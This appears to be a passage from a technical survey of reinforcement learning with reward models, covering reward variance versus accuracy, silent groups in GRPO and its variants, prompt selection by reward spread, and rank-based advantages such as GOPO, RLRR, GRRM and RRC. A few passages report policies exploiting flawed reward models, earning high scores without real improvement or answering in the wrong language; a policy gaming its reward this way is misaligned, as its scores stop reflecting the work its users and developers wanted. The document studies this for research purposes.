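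The researchers put all the scores on a common scale so the variance would reflect how well each model separates the policy's responses. The accuracies below are pair accuracies.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
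| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Each reward model then provided the rewards for training a policy, the language model Pythia-2.8B, with RLOO. The next table shows how each property of the reward models correlates with the policy's gain after one pass through the prompts.

| Property | Gain in the reward used for training | Gain in the true reward |
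|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, whose variance was 0.256.

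The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the squeezed model. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models in the same order, so comparing those models can't show which of the two matters more. The squeezed model breaks this pattern, with perfect accuracy but the lowest variance. It is good evidence that accuracy alone is not enough, but poor evidence that accurate reward models usually train policies poorly.

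Six models are also very few for estimating a correlation. The rank correlation between variance and the true gain was 0.714, and a random ordering of six models would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The averaged measure had the highest correlation with the true gain, which makes sense because a policy needs a signal that is both strong and correct. But the average has no fixed meaning, since the variance in it depends on the scale the researchers chose.

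The correlations describe early training. Over longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The preferences were simulated, so the results do not reflect the disagreements and mistakes of human annotators.

A second experiment shows that high variance is not enough either. The researchers trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies on four public reward models. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in the reward used for training. But its accuracy was low, at 65.4 on RewardBench against 90.9 for the best of the four, and the gain did not carry over to the true reward. The best reward model for raising the true reward depended on the policy.

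### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

A reward model can be much more accurate on benchmark responses than on the policy's own responses. Of the five models, the one trained without on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy (76.2%) but the lowest on-policy accuracy (58.7%). In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, policies trained with such models tended to earn high scores without improving.

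Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on responses from the model being optimised. The two results are compatible. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, and wrong labels probably lower accuracy on every kind of response. The Pythia reward models differed in the responses they had learned from, so their accuracy on one kind of response was a poor predictor of their accuracy on the other. The Pythia case is closer to that of a developer who downloads a reward model trained on other language models' answers.

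### Right-or-wrong rewards and silent groups

The link between spread and learning is easiest to calculate when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Since $1^2=1$ and $0^2=0$, the average squared reward is also $p$, and the variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p-p^2 = p(1-p).$$

It is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails.

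Training uses a finite group, and all $G$ answers may get the same mark by chance. Every advantage is then zero and the group contributes no reward signal. Bay and Yearick call this a silent group. The chance that all answers are right is $p^G$ and the chance that all are wrong is $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of a correct answer | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
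|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 90% (or 10%) | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% (or 1%) | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups restore the learning signal for prompts of medium difficulty but help much less with very easy or very hard ones. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would give no learning signal, and with groups of 64, 17% would give none. They say 11.2% of the problems would give no signal at any group size because the model got them right either every time or never. That figure is slightly too high, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

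*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports similar waste in a training run. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts or solved all eight on 51% of the problems in a mathematics collection. When training drew prompts at random, 48% of the groups of eight responses had no reward spread and so gave the policy no learning signal.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case at Meta in *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*. They trained a language model to predict which forum post a user would engage with next, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with a reward for an exact match. Correct predictions were so rare that about 95% of the groups gave no learning signal. The share of users whose next post appeared among ten predictions fell from 6.67% to 6.51%. A second reward, which gave extra credit for ranking the correct post higher,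 made no difference because most groups had no correct post to rank. Li and colleagues suggest partial credit for near misses, so that rewards would differ within more groups. They also think reinforcement learning had little to improve because each prediction was only three tokens long.

### The group's standard deviation in GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Bay and Yearick derive an exact formula for how the spread enters a GRPO update when rewards are right or wrong. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. The standard deviation of the rewards is then

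$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Write $s_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, which is the direction that makes the answer more likely. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of these directions over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong answer $-k/(G\sigma)$. In the average over the group, the correct answers therefore pull along $\bar s_+$ with a total weight of $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$, and the wrong answers push away from $\bar s_-$ with the same weight. Since $k(G-k)/G^2$ is just $\sigma^2$, this weight equals $\sigma$, and the update is

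$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

By the group-standard-deviation identity, GRPO's update is proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of rewards within a group, even though GRPO divides by $\sigma$. Without that division, the update would be proportional to $\sigma^2$.

Two variants of GRPO treat this quantity differently. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") leaves out the division by $\sigma$ and so uses $\sigma^2$. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups with $\sigma=0$ and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Both variants also make other changes that the identity does not cover.

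| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO weight, $\sigma$ | Dr. GRPO weight, $\sigma^2$ | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | Replaces the group |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Same weight as GRPO |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | Same weight as GRPO |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Same weight as GRPO |

An evenly split group has 1.5 times the weight of a group with one correct answer under GRPO, and 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts than Dr. GRPO does. In the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average pass rate, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO's objective, raising a pass rate from 5% to 6% counts about twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

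In a simulation with groups of eight and starting difficulties from Big-Math, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. DAPO improved fastest per update but had to sample 3.5 times as many answers. Each prompt in the simulation had its own single parameter, so learning to solve one problem could not help with another. GRPO's updates are also at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate, because $\sigma$ never exceeds one half, so part of its lead may come from larger steps in general.

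Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size of the training update. This is true in their simulation, where $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ always has length 1. In a language model that length varies, because answers differ in wording and other ways unrelated to correctness. If these unrelated differences are independent between answers and have an average squared length of $v$, their contribution to $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ has a typical length of $\sqrt{v/G}/\sigma$. Multiplying by $\sigma$ gives $\sqrt{v/G}$, so the random part of a GRPO update is about the same size in every group with $\sigma>0$, while the useful part still grows with $\sigma$.

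A group with one correct answer out of eight can therefore produce a large update that is mostly random. Removing the division gives the group less influence relative to others, but it doesn't make the update's direction more reliable, because it scales the random and non-random parts equally.

### What division does to a reward model's scores

When scores are continuous, it is rare for every response in a group to get the same score and leave the policy with no learning signal. Groups with a small spread are common, though, and dividing by the standard deviation has a large effect on them.

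The four summaries have a mean score of 0.925 and a standard deviation of 0.904. The table shows their advantages computed from the original scores and from the same scores divided by ten.

| Response | GRPO, original | GRPO, divided by ten | RLOO, original | RLOO, divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
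| D | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.90 | −0.19 |

Dividing every score by ten does not change GRPO's advantages, because the mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Some implementations add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, which makes a slight difference when scores are very close together. RLOO's advantages fall by a factor of ten, so its updates are smaller and the reward has less weight relative to the KL penalty. Maximising $r/10-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ leads to the same policy as maximising $r-10\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$.

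GRPO thus removes any compression that shrinks all the reward gaps in a group by the same factor. A reward model like the squeezed version of ArmoRM should work much better with GRPO than with RLOO, as long as it ranks even very close responses correctly. The main Pythia experiment didn't test this because it used RLOO.

GRPO's drawback is that it also magnifies meaningless differences. Suppose the policy writes four near-identical summaries of equal quality, and small quirks in the reward model lead to scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.02 and 0.99. GRPO turns these into advantages of 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 and −1.34. Their absolute values add up to slightly more than those for A, B, C and D, although the policy has nothing to learn from this group. With RLOO, all four advantages are between −0.02 and 0.02.

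The harm depends on how large the scoring errors are relative to the real differences in quality. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.9, about 99% of the variance in scores is real. In a group where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the real share is 20%, yet GRPO gives both groups advantages of the same overall size because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Methods that skip this division give the second group much less influence.

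Multiplying all rewards by a constant to speed up training with such a method did not change the main trends in preliminary experiments for *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The researchers point out that when the reward variance is low, random sampling error can dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling the rewards magnifies that error too. Common optimisers such as Adam also adjust for the size of the gradient, which cancels much of the effect of scaling. The researchers suggest using larger groups or training the reward model to leave a bigger margin between responses, but how best to increase the variance remains an open question.

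### Whether leaving out silent groups causes bias

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that measuring advantage relative to a group distorts it. They compare each answer's advantage with what it would be if the policy's true pass rate were known. For right-or-wrong rewards, they look only at groups with both correct and wrong answers. On hard prompts, these groups contain more correct answers than average, so correct answers get too little credit. On easy prompts, wrong answers get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the distortion.

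If a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.95. In groups of eight that contain both correct and wrong answers, its average is 0.83, almost entirely because the answer counts towards its own group mean. RLOO leaves the answer out of its baseline and gives about 0.95. With the group mean as the baseline, wrong answers in these groups average −0.145 instead of −0.05. This error is slightly smaller in absolute terms, but it makes the penalty nearly three times as large as it should be.

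This does not bias training as a whole. A silent group contributes nothing whether or not the algorithm keeps it. Only 34% of this prompt's groups are mixed, and their average update is about three times the average over all groups, so the two effects cancel. Yang and colleagues note that the bias disappears when silent groups count in the average. Their remedy uses the policy's recent results to give hard prompts more weight and easy ones less, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may only mean that extra weight on hard prompts is useful.

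### Choosing prompts by their expected spread

Sampling answers takes up much of the compute in policy training, so several teams have tried to avoid prompts for which every answer in a group would get the same reward, leaving the policy no learning signal. DAPO detects these groups only after sampling all their answers. Newer methods try to predict the reward spread before sampling or estimate it from a few answers.

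Koyluoglu predicts reward spread from past results. The method first sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model gets right. It keeps a running estimate of each bin's current reward spread, with an error range. To choose a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's range and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest value. The estimates for bins it has not tried recently become more uncertain, so it may choose those bins again as the policy improves.

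The study compared this method with random selection in ten combinations of batch size and group size, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The best accuracy on held-out mathematics problems was 42.9% with the new method and 41.6% with random selection, starting from 37.5%. The improvement over random selection averaged only 0.64 points across the ten combinations, and random selection did better in three, all with four prompts per step. The next table compares several methods with eight prompts per step and eight answers per prompt.

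| Selection method | Accuracy | Silent groups in training | Answers sampled per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Drop prompts solved 0 or 8 times before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed weights for each bin | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| Predicted spread | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

DAPO matched the predicted-spread method but needed about twice as many answers. The simpler methods that fix their choices before training got roughly half to two thirds of the improvement. Each method had two runs, and single runs varied by about 0.8 points, so the differences among the last three rows could be due to chance.

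Across the ten combinations, the share of silent groups removed had about zero correlation with the improvement in accuracy, so removing them did not by itself explain the gains. The mix of difficulty levels within a training step predicted the improvement much better, with a correlation of 0.88. But when Koyluoglu deliberately increased that mix, accuracy rose much less than this relationship predicted, so something else probably affects both the mix and accuracy.

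The efficiency figures also leave out the computation needed to sort the prompts. Sorting took 303,760 answers, 19 times as many as a full training run in the table's setting. The method saves computation only if developers reuse the sorted collection many times or estimate difficulty with less computation.

Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, try to predict reward spread later in training. A problem whose pass rate rises from 5% to 20% becomes more useful, because its silent-group rate with eight answers falls from 66% to 17%. One whose pass rate rises from 55% to 92% becomes less useful, because its silent-group rate rises from 1% to 51%. To tell such problems apart, the team briefly trained a copy of the model on 512 problems and compared its results on the whole collection with the original model's. They then favoured problems that the copy had started to answer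 correctly but was not close to solving.

On mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this preparation raised the share of non-silent groups from 45.8% to 60.7%, and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. It used 14.7% as many answers as the main training run. Combining it with DAPO's rule for replacing silent groups raised accuracy to 40.1%.

Other methods test the prompts during training. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) sample a few answers for three times as many prompts as they need. They keep the prompts with a pass rate between 12.5% and 75% and sample the remaining answers only for those. The range favours hard prompts because they are likely to become more informative as the policy improves. With 64 or 128 answers per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many answers as this method to reach the same accuracy.

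The saving was smaller with 16 answers per prompt, since the test used half of them. It was a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for two model sizes and almost nothing for the other two. Each training step samples more answers than a step of ordinary GRPO, and took 21% longer with the largest model. The method saves time only if it reduces the number of steps enough to make up for this.

Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, divide the testing into several rounds. Every prompt starts with a few answers, and in each round the prompts with the highest observed variance get more. The method reached the target accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer answers than GRPO in mathematics and 1.49 times fewer in programming. But a small first round can miss useful prompts, because a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all of its first four attempts 66% of the time.

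Jiang and colleagues also give a formula in which the method's advantage over GRPO grows with the number of rounds. It assumes that variance across prompts follows a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. But the variance of right-or-wrong rewards cannot exceed 0.25 when the rewards are 0 and 1, so the predicted growth cannot continue indefinitely. The measured savings are better evidence for the method than the formula is.

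### Selecting prompts with a reward model

Nearly all these results come from tasks with answers that a program can check, so a mixed group shows that the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With a reward model, a wide spread could instead come from scoring errors, as the results for RM-Gemma-2B suggest. Choosing prompts by spread might then concentrate training on prompts where the reward model is least reliable. Kim and colleagues leave the extension to learned reward models for future work.

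The closest test so far is Koyluoglu's experiment with an AI agent that writes financial research reports. A language model graded each report by the share of rubric criteria the report met. Only 1.1% of groups were silent, compared with about half in mathematics, so removing them would save little. The reward spread was also similar across most prompts. Across five bins of prompts sorted by average reward, the mean spread was 0.07 in the hardest bin and 0.11 to 0.13 in the others.

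Selecting prompts by spread needed 45% of the answers to reach about the same final score as random selection, but further training did not improve the score. The study ran each method only once, and the early leads of 2 to 3 points were within the margin of error. A developer selecting prompts this way with a reward model could first have a second reward model score a sample of the high-spread groups. If the two models often rank the answers differently, the spread is probably a poor guide to what the policy can learn.

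## Using ranks instead of scores to train the policy

Ranking losses train a reward model to order responses by quality, but GRPO and RLOO also use the gaps between its scores. These gaps are less reliable than the order because rankings don't record them and long training can inflate them. Several methods from 2026 therefore train the policy on the order of a group's responses, or on rewards rebuilt from comparisons.

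GRPO already corrects part of this mismatch, because its advantages stay the same when all the scores in a group are shifted or rescaled together. It does not correct uneven spacing within a group, such as one extreme score, but using ranks does.

### From ranks to advantages

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep GRPO's training procedure and change only the advantage. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), sorts the $G$ responses in a group by reward. The response in position $\rho$ gets

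$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1}.$$

The best response always gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The table shows these values for the four news summaries, ordered by the reward model's scores. The last column shows GOPO's advantages divided by their standard deviation, which gives them the same overall size as GRPO's.

| Response | Score | GRPO | GOPO | GOPO, rescaled |
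|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.08 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.58 | −2.00 | −1.34 |

The reward model's mistake on B and C does little harm under GRPO, because both summaries get small positive advantages. Using ranks makes the gap between those advantages four times as large, even after rescaling, and pushes the policy away from the second-best summary.

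Ranks help when a score is far off. Suppose the reward model had given D −10 instead of −0.5. GRPO's advantages for A, C and B would become 0.70, 0.54 and 0.49, so the policy would learn to avoid D but would learn very little about which of the others is best. GOPO's advantages would stay the same.

If the extreme score is correct, though, ignoring its size loses information. Suppose a group of eight contains one excellent response and seven equally useless ones. GRPO gives the excellent response an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. GOPO has to put the useless responses in some order, so three of them get positive advantages of 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29.

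If tiny random errors decide the order of equally good responses, the unwanted updates cancel out over many groups and only make training noisier. A consistent bias is worse because it doesn't cancel out. If the reward model slightly prefers longer answers, length will decide the order of responses that are otherwise equal, and ranking will turn that slight preference into a full rank difference every time.

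### Faster learning with larger updates

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarisation, chat and instruction following. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, sampling eight responses per prompt and using the same reward models for both methods. In summarisation and chat, GOPO reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in roughly half as many steps.

GPT-5 also compared the two policies' answers at matching points in training. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won an average of 57% of comparisons on summarisation and 53% on chat. With the 4-billion-parameter model on summarisation, its win rate averaged 57% over the first three checkpoints but 50% over the last three. In that case, using ranks sped up learning but did not produce a better final policy.

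Some of the extra speed may come from larger updates. The average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

under GOPO. For groups of eight this is 1.71, so GOPO's advantages are typically 31% larger. That gives the reward more weight against the KL penalty, and Choi and colleagues report that GOPO's policies moved away from their starting point faster. They present the larger gradients as a reason for the faster learning, but their theorem measures only the random part of the gradient, which is noise. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 in a control run would show how much of the speed comes from using ranks.

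### How little the learned order adds in mathematics

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use ranks mainly to get a training signal from groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In their mathematics experiments, the share of groups with both correct and wrong answers fell from about 60% to 40% during GRPO training. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), ranks the answers in every group.

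The order of the responses comes partly from a Ranking Reward Model, a language model that takes four responses together and predicts their ranking. Correct answers always rank above wrong ones, and among correct answers, much shorter ones rank above longer ones. The predicted ranking determines the rest of the order. For a group of eight, the model is run on two sets of four, so the best response in each set gets the same initial rank even if one set is much stronger.

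For tasks with checkable answers, RLRR adds a small bonus to the usual mark of 1 or 0:

$$\text{reward} = \text{mark} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{G}{\text{rank}}-1\Big).$$

The bonus is about 0.1 for the top answer in a group of eight and 0 for the last. For tasks without checkable answers, RLRR uses evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0. After GRPO's normalisation, these give the same advantages as the rescaled GOPO column above.

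Niu and colleagues point out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, while the variance of ordinary reward scores has no limit. This bound does not apply to GRPO's advantages, which have a variance of 1 with either kind of reward. Ranks protect against outliers because they are evenly spaced.

To test how much the learned order matters, Niu and colleagues also trained a policy with a random order that kept correct answers above wrong ones.

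| Method | Average over four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.3 |
| Random order, correct answers first | 37.5 |
| RLRR with the Ranking Reward Model | 38.0 |

The random order produced about 70% of the improvement. Only part of the remaining half point comes from the learned order, because the full method also favours shorter answers. Without the preference for shorter answers, RLRR averaged 37.7 on the same benchmarks, 0.2 points above the random order.

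A random order can help because RLRR also limits the advantages. A correct answer never gets less than −0.001, and a wrong answer never gets more than 0.001. Suppose all eight answers are correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales up the small bonuses, so the top four answers get advantages between 0.47 and 1.12. The limit then raises the negative advantages of the other four almost to zero. The average is +0.45 whatever the order, or −0.45 if all eight answers are wrong.

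If the random run used the same limits, it also trained the policy to favour correct answers and avoid wrong ones in groups that otherwise gave no training signal. That would explain most of the gain without any information about which correct answer is best.

The results for different group sizes fit this explanation. On average across eight mathematics benchmarks, RLRR scored 0.4 points higher than GRPO with four answers per group and 1.0 point higher with eight. With 16 answers, when fewer groups lack a training signal, both methods averaged 55.4.

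### Judging the whole group together

Developers can obtain ranks by sorting separate scores, but a judge that reads the whole group can compare responses directly. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use such a judge for machine translation in *GRRM*. They found that a language model judging one translation at a time often gives the top score to several translations of different quality, so GRPO gets no training signal from the differences between them.

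The Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) reads the candidates together, writes a comparison, ranks them and then gives scores that follow the ranking. The policy trains on these scores, so unlike GOPO, this method still uses the size of the gaps between them. GRRM first learned from rankings by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of pairs it ordered correctly.

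On a test of difficult Chinese-English translations, each judge had to prefer an expert's translation to one written by a language model.

| Judge | Pair accuracy, one at a time | Pair accuracy, together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2% | 81.8% |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter judge | 38.4% | 73.9% |

Ties count as mistakes here, so judges can score below 50%. A Bradley-Terry reward model, which also scores translations separately but seldom produces ties, reached 58.8%. Averaged over all the outside tests, GRRM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model was much smaller, at 64.4% to 62.1%.

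The choice of reward model affected the trained policies more for some target languages than for others. For ordinary Chinese-to-English translation, another language model rated the policies trained with the Bradley-Terry model, the one-at-a-time judge and GRRM at 88.9, 89.0 and 89.9 out of 100. For English into seven other languages, the ratings were 64.9, 8.2 and 83.9, in the same order. Yang and colleagues found that the first two reward models let policies answer in English when the task required another language. GRRM's large lead in those languages therefore comes at least partly from penalising this failure, rather than from distinguishing more finely between good translations.

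Yang and colleagues warn that the best translation in a poor group still gets a high relative score. This also happens in GRPO when each translation is scored separately, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

### Allowing ties between correct answers

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, rank only answers that a program has already marked correct. They train a model on questions about images, where it sometimes gives the right answer after reasoning that supports a different one. A judge reads all the correct answers to a question together and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. Each answer then gets

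$$s = \frac{\text{answers in lower tiers} + \tfrac12\,(\text{other answers in the same tier})}{\text{correct answers}-1},$$

minus the average of $s$ over the correct answers. If the tiers are A, then B and C together, then D, the adjustments are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding them to the mark of 1 gives totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while wrong answers stay at zero. Poor reasoning therefore lowers a correct answer's reward but never below that of a wrong answer.

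Allowing ties keeps the judge from ranking equally good answers differently. But a group still gives the policy no training signal if every answer is correct and the judge puts them all in one tier.

The study's main measure is the share of answers that are correct and supported by their reasoning. This share was 47.4% with correctness as the only reward, 52.3% when the judge scored answers separately, and 54.7% with group ranking. The exact conversion from ranks to rewards mattered little. Three alternative conversions, including one that gave the top answers a much larger lead, scored between 53.2% and the main version's 54.7%.

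Jia and colleagues also tested the judge's consistency by repeating its judgments four times on answers to 500 questions. The average variance of an answer's reward fell from 0.026 with separate scores to 0.016 with group ranking. But this average includes wrong answers, whose ranking reward is always zero and so never varies. If 38% of the answers were wrong, those zeros alone could account for the drop. Measuring the variance only on the ranked answers would be a fairer test.

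### Keeping the margins

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward should preserve the size of quality differences as well as their order. If the rewards are the responses' true qualities, only shifted or stretched, GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the true qualities. Any other change to the spacing between rewards alters how much each response counts.

Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) is a method for generative reward models, which write out a judgment of two responses. Developers usually use the probability of the final verdict as the reward. When the model reasons first, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, and it reflects the model's confidence as well as the quality of the response. RRC instead bases the reward on how many comparisons a response wins, either against the other samples in its group or against anchors, which are responses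 from a fixed reference policy.

Wang and colleagues say that both kinds of count preserve margins. For wins within the group, this is true only if the judge's verdicts vary or conflict. If its comparisons are consistent, the best of four responses has three wins, the next has two and so on, so the counts give no more information than the ranks.

To illustrate the difference, the table shows the advantages GRPO would compute for the summaries from several kinds of reward. Suppose there are eight anchors, which the reward model would score 1.9, 1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and −0.8.

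| Response | Original scores | Wins within the group | Sum of win probabilities | Wins against anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.08 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| D | −1.58 | −1.34 | −1.56 | −1.51 |

Adding up Bradley-Terry win probabilities almost reproduces the original advantages. Anchors also keep A well ahead, because three of them fall between A and C. They give B and C equal rewards, because both beat the same five anchors. RRC uses majority voting and removes cycles to make its rankings more robust, and both steps push the counts within the group towards plain ranks.

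Anchors have their own drawbacks. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, while comparing every pair within the group takes 28. Fixed anchors can also become too easy to beat as the policy improves. Once every response beats all of them, the responses receive equal rewards and the group provides no training signal.

The table below shows the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2, for two sizes of reward model.

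| Source of reward | 3-billion reward model | 8-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar reward model | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Verdict probability | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |

With the same generative reward model, counting wins worked better than the probability method, but it also compared each response with seven or eight others instead of a single reference. Averaging the probability over eight references would separate the effect of counting wins from the effect of using more comparisons. The differences between the last two rows are small and inconsistent, so they give little support to the claim that margins matter.

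### Breaking ties in rubric rewards

Rubric rewards often tie, because two responses that satisfy different criteria can earn the same number of points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, separate them with a model from educational testing. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which determines how sharply it distinguishes good responses from bad. The chance that a response of quality $z$ satisfies it is

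$$P = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given all the verdicts and a normal prior centred on zero.

Suppose a rubric has two criteria with difficulties of 0 and 2, both discriminations are 1 and the prior variance is 1. A response that satisfies only the easier criterion gets a reward of 0.43, and one that satisfies only the harder criterion gets 0.62. If the difficulties are −2 and 0 instead, the order reverses. The response that satisfies only the easier criterion gets −0.43, and the one that satisfies only the harder criterion gets −0.62, because failing a very easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality. The ranking of two responses that each satisfy one criterion therefore depends on a statistical assumption,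 and one wrong verdict on a very easy criterion can distort the reward considerably.

The method produced 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than adding points, depending on the dataset and policy, but fewer ties did not always produce a better policy. Compared with GRPO on rubric points, the average share of criteria satisfied across four datasets was 1.7 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.1 higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.2 lower for Qwen3.5-2B. Each result comes from one training run.

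Yazdani and colleagues also added artificial errors to the judge's verdicts and checked how well each reward preserved the original advantages. The item-response reward preserved them better when the errors affected particular criteria, but plain criterion scores did better when the errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge's excess leniency varied with response length.

The same model can reduce the number of judgments by selecting the criteria with the most Fisher information about the current responses. With half the criteria, its average score was within 0.1 points of GRPO's with the full rubric, and judging took about half as long.

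### Where each choice has worked

The clearest gains from ranks alone are in summarisation and open-ended writing. Niu and colleagues trained policies on a writing task with two existing reward models, using either the models' scores or the ranks of those scores as the reward. Using ranks raised the benchmark result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. The result was 81.3 with their Ranking Reward Model, which reads the responses together, but they trained that model on different data, so its much larger lead may not come from reading the responses together. A scalar reward model trained on the same rankings would be a fair comparison.

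In chat, ranks have a smaller advantage over scores from the same reward model. In mathematics, most of RLRR's gain did not depend on a learned order, and GRPO matched it by using larger groups.

Scores have worked better than ranks where the spacing between scores carries useful information. In the LiRE robot experiments, changing only the spacing more than doubled the success rate at closing a box. Scores also make sense when many responses are nearly equal and the reward model has a known bias, because ranks would magnify that bias.

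Developers who want the stability of ranks can avoid some of the forced gaps by treating scores as tied when they differ by less than the reward model's usual error. If B and C counted as a tie in the running example, their rank-based advantages would both be zero, and the reward model's mistake would no longer push the policy towards C and away from B.
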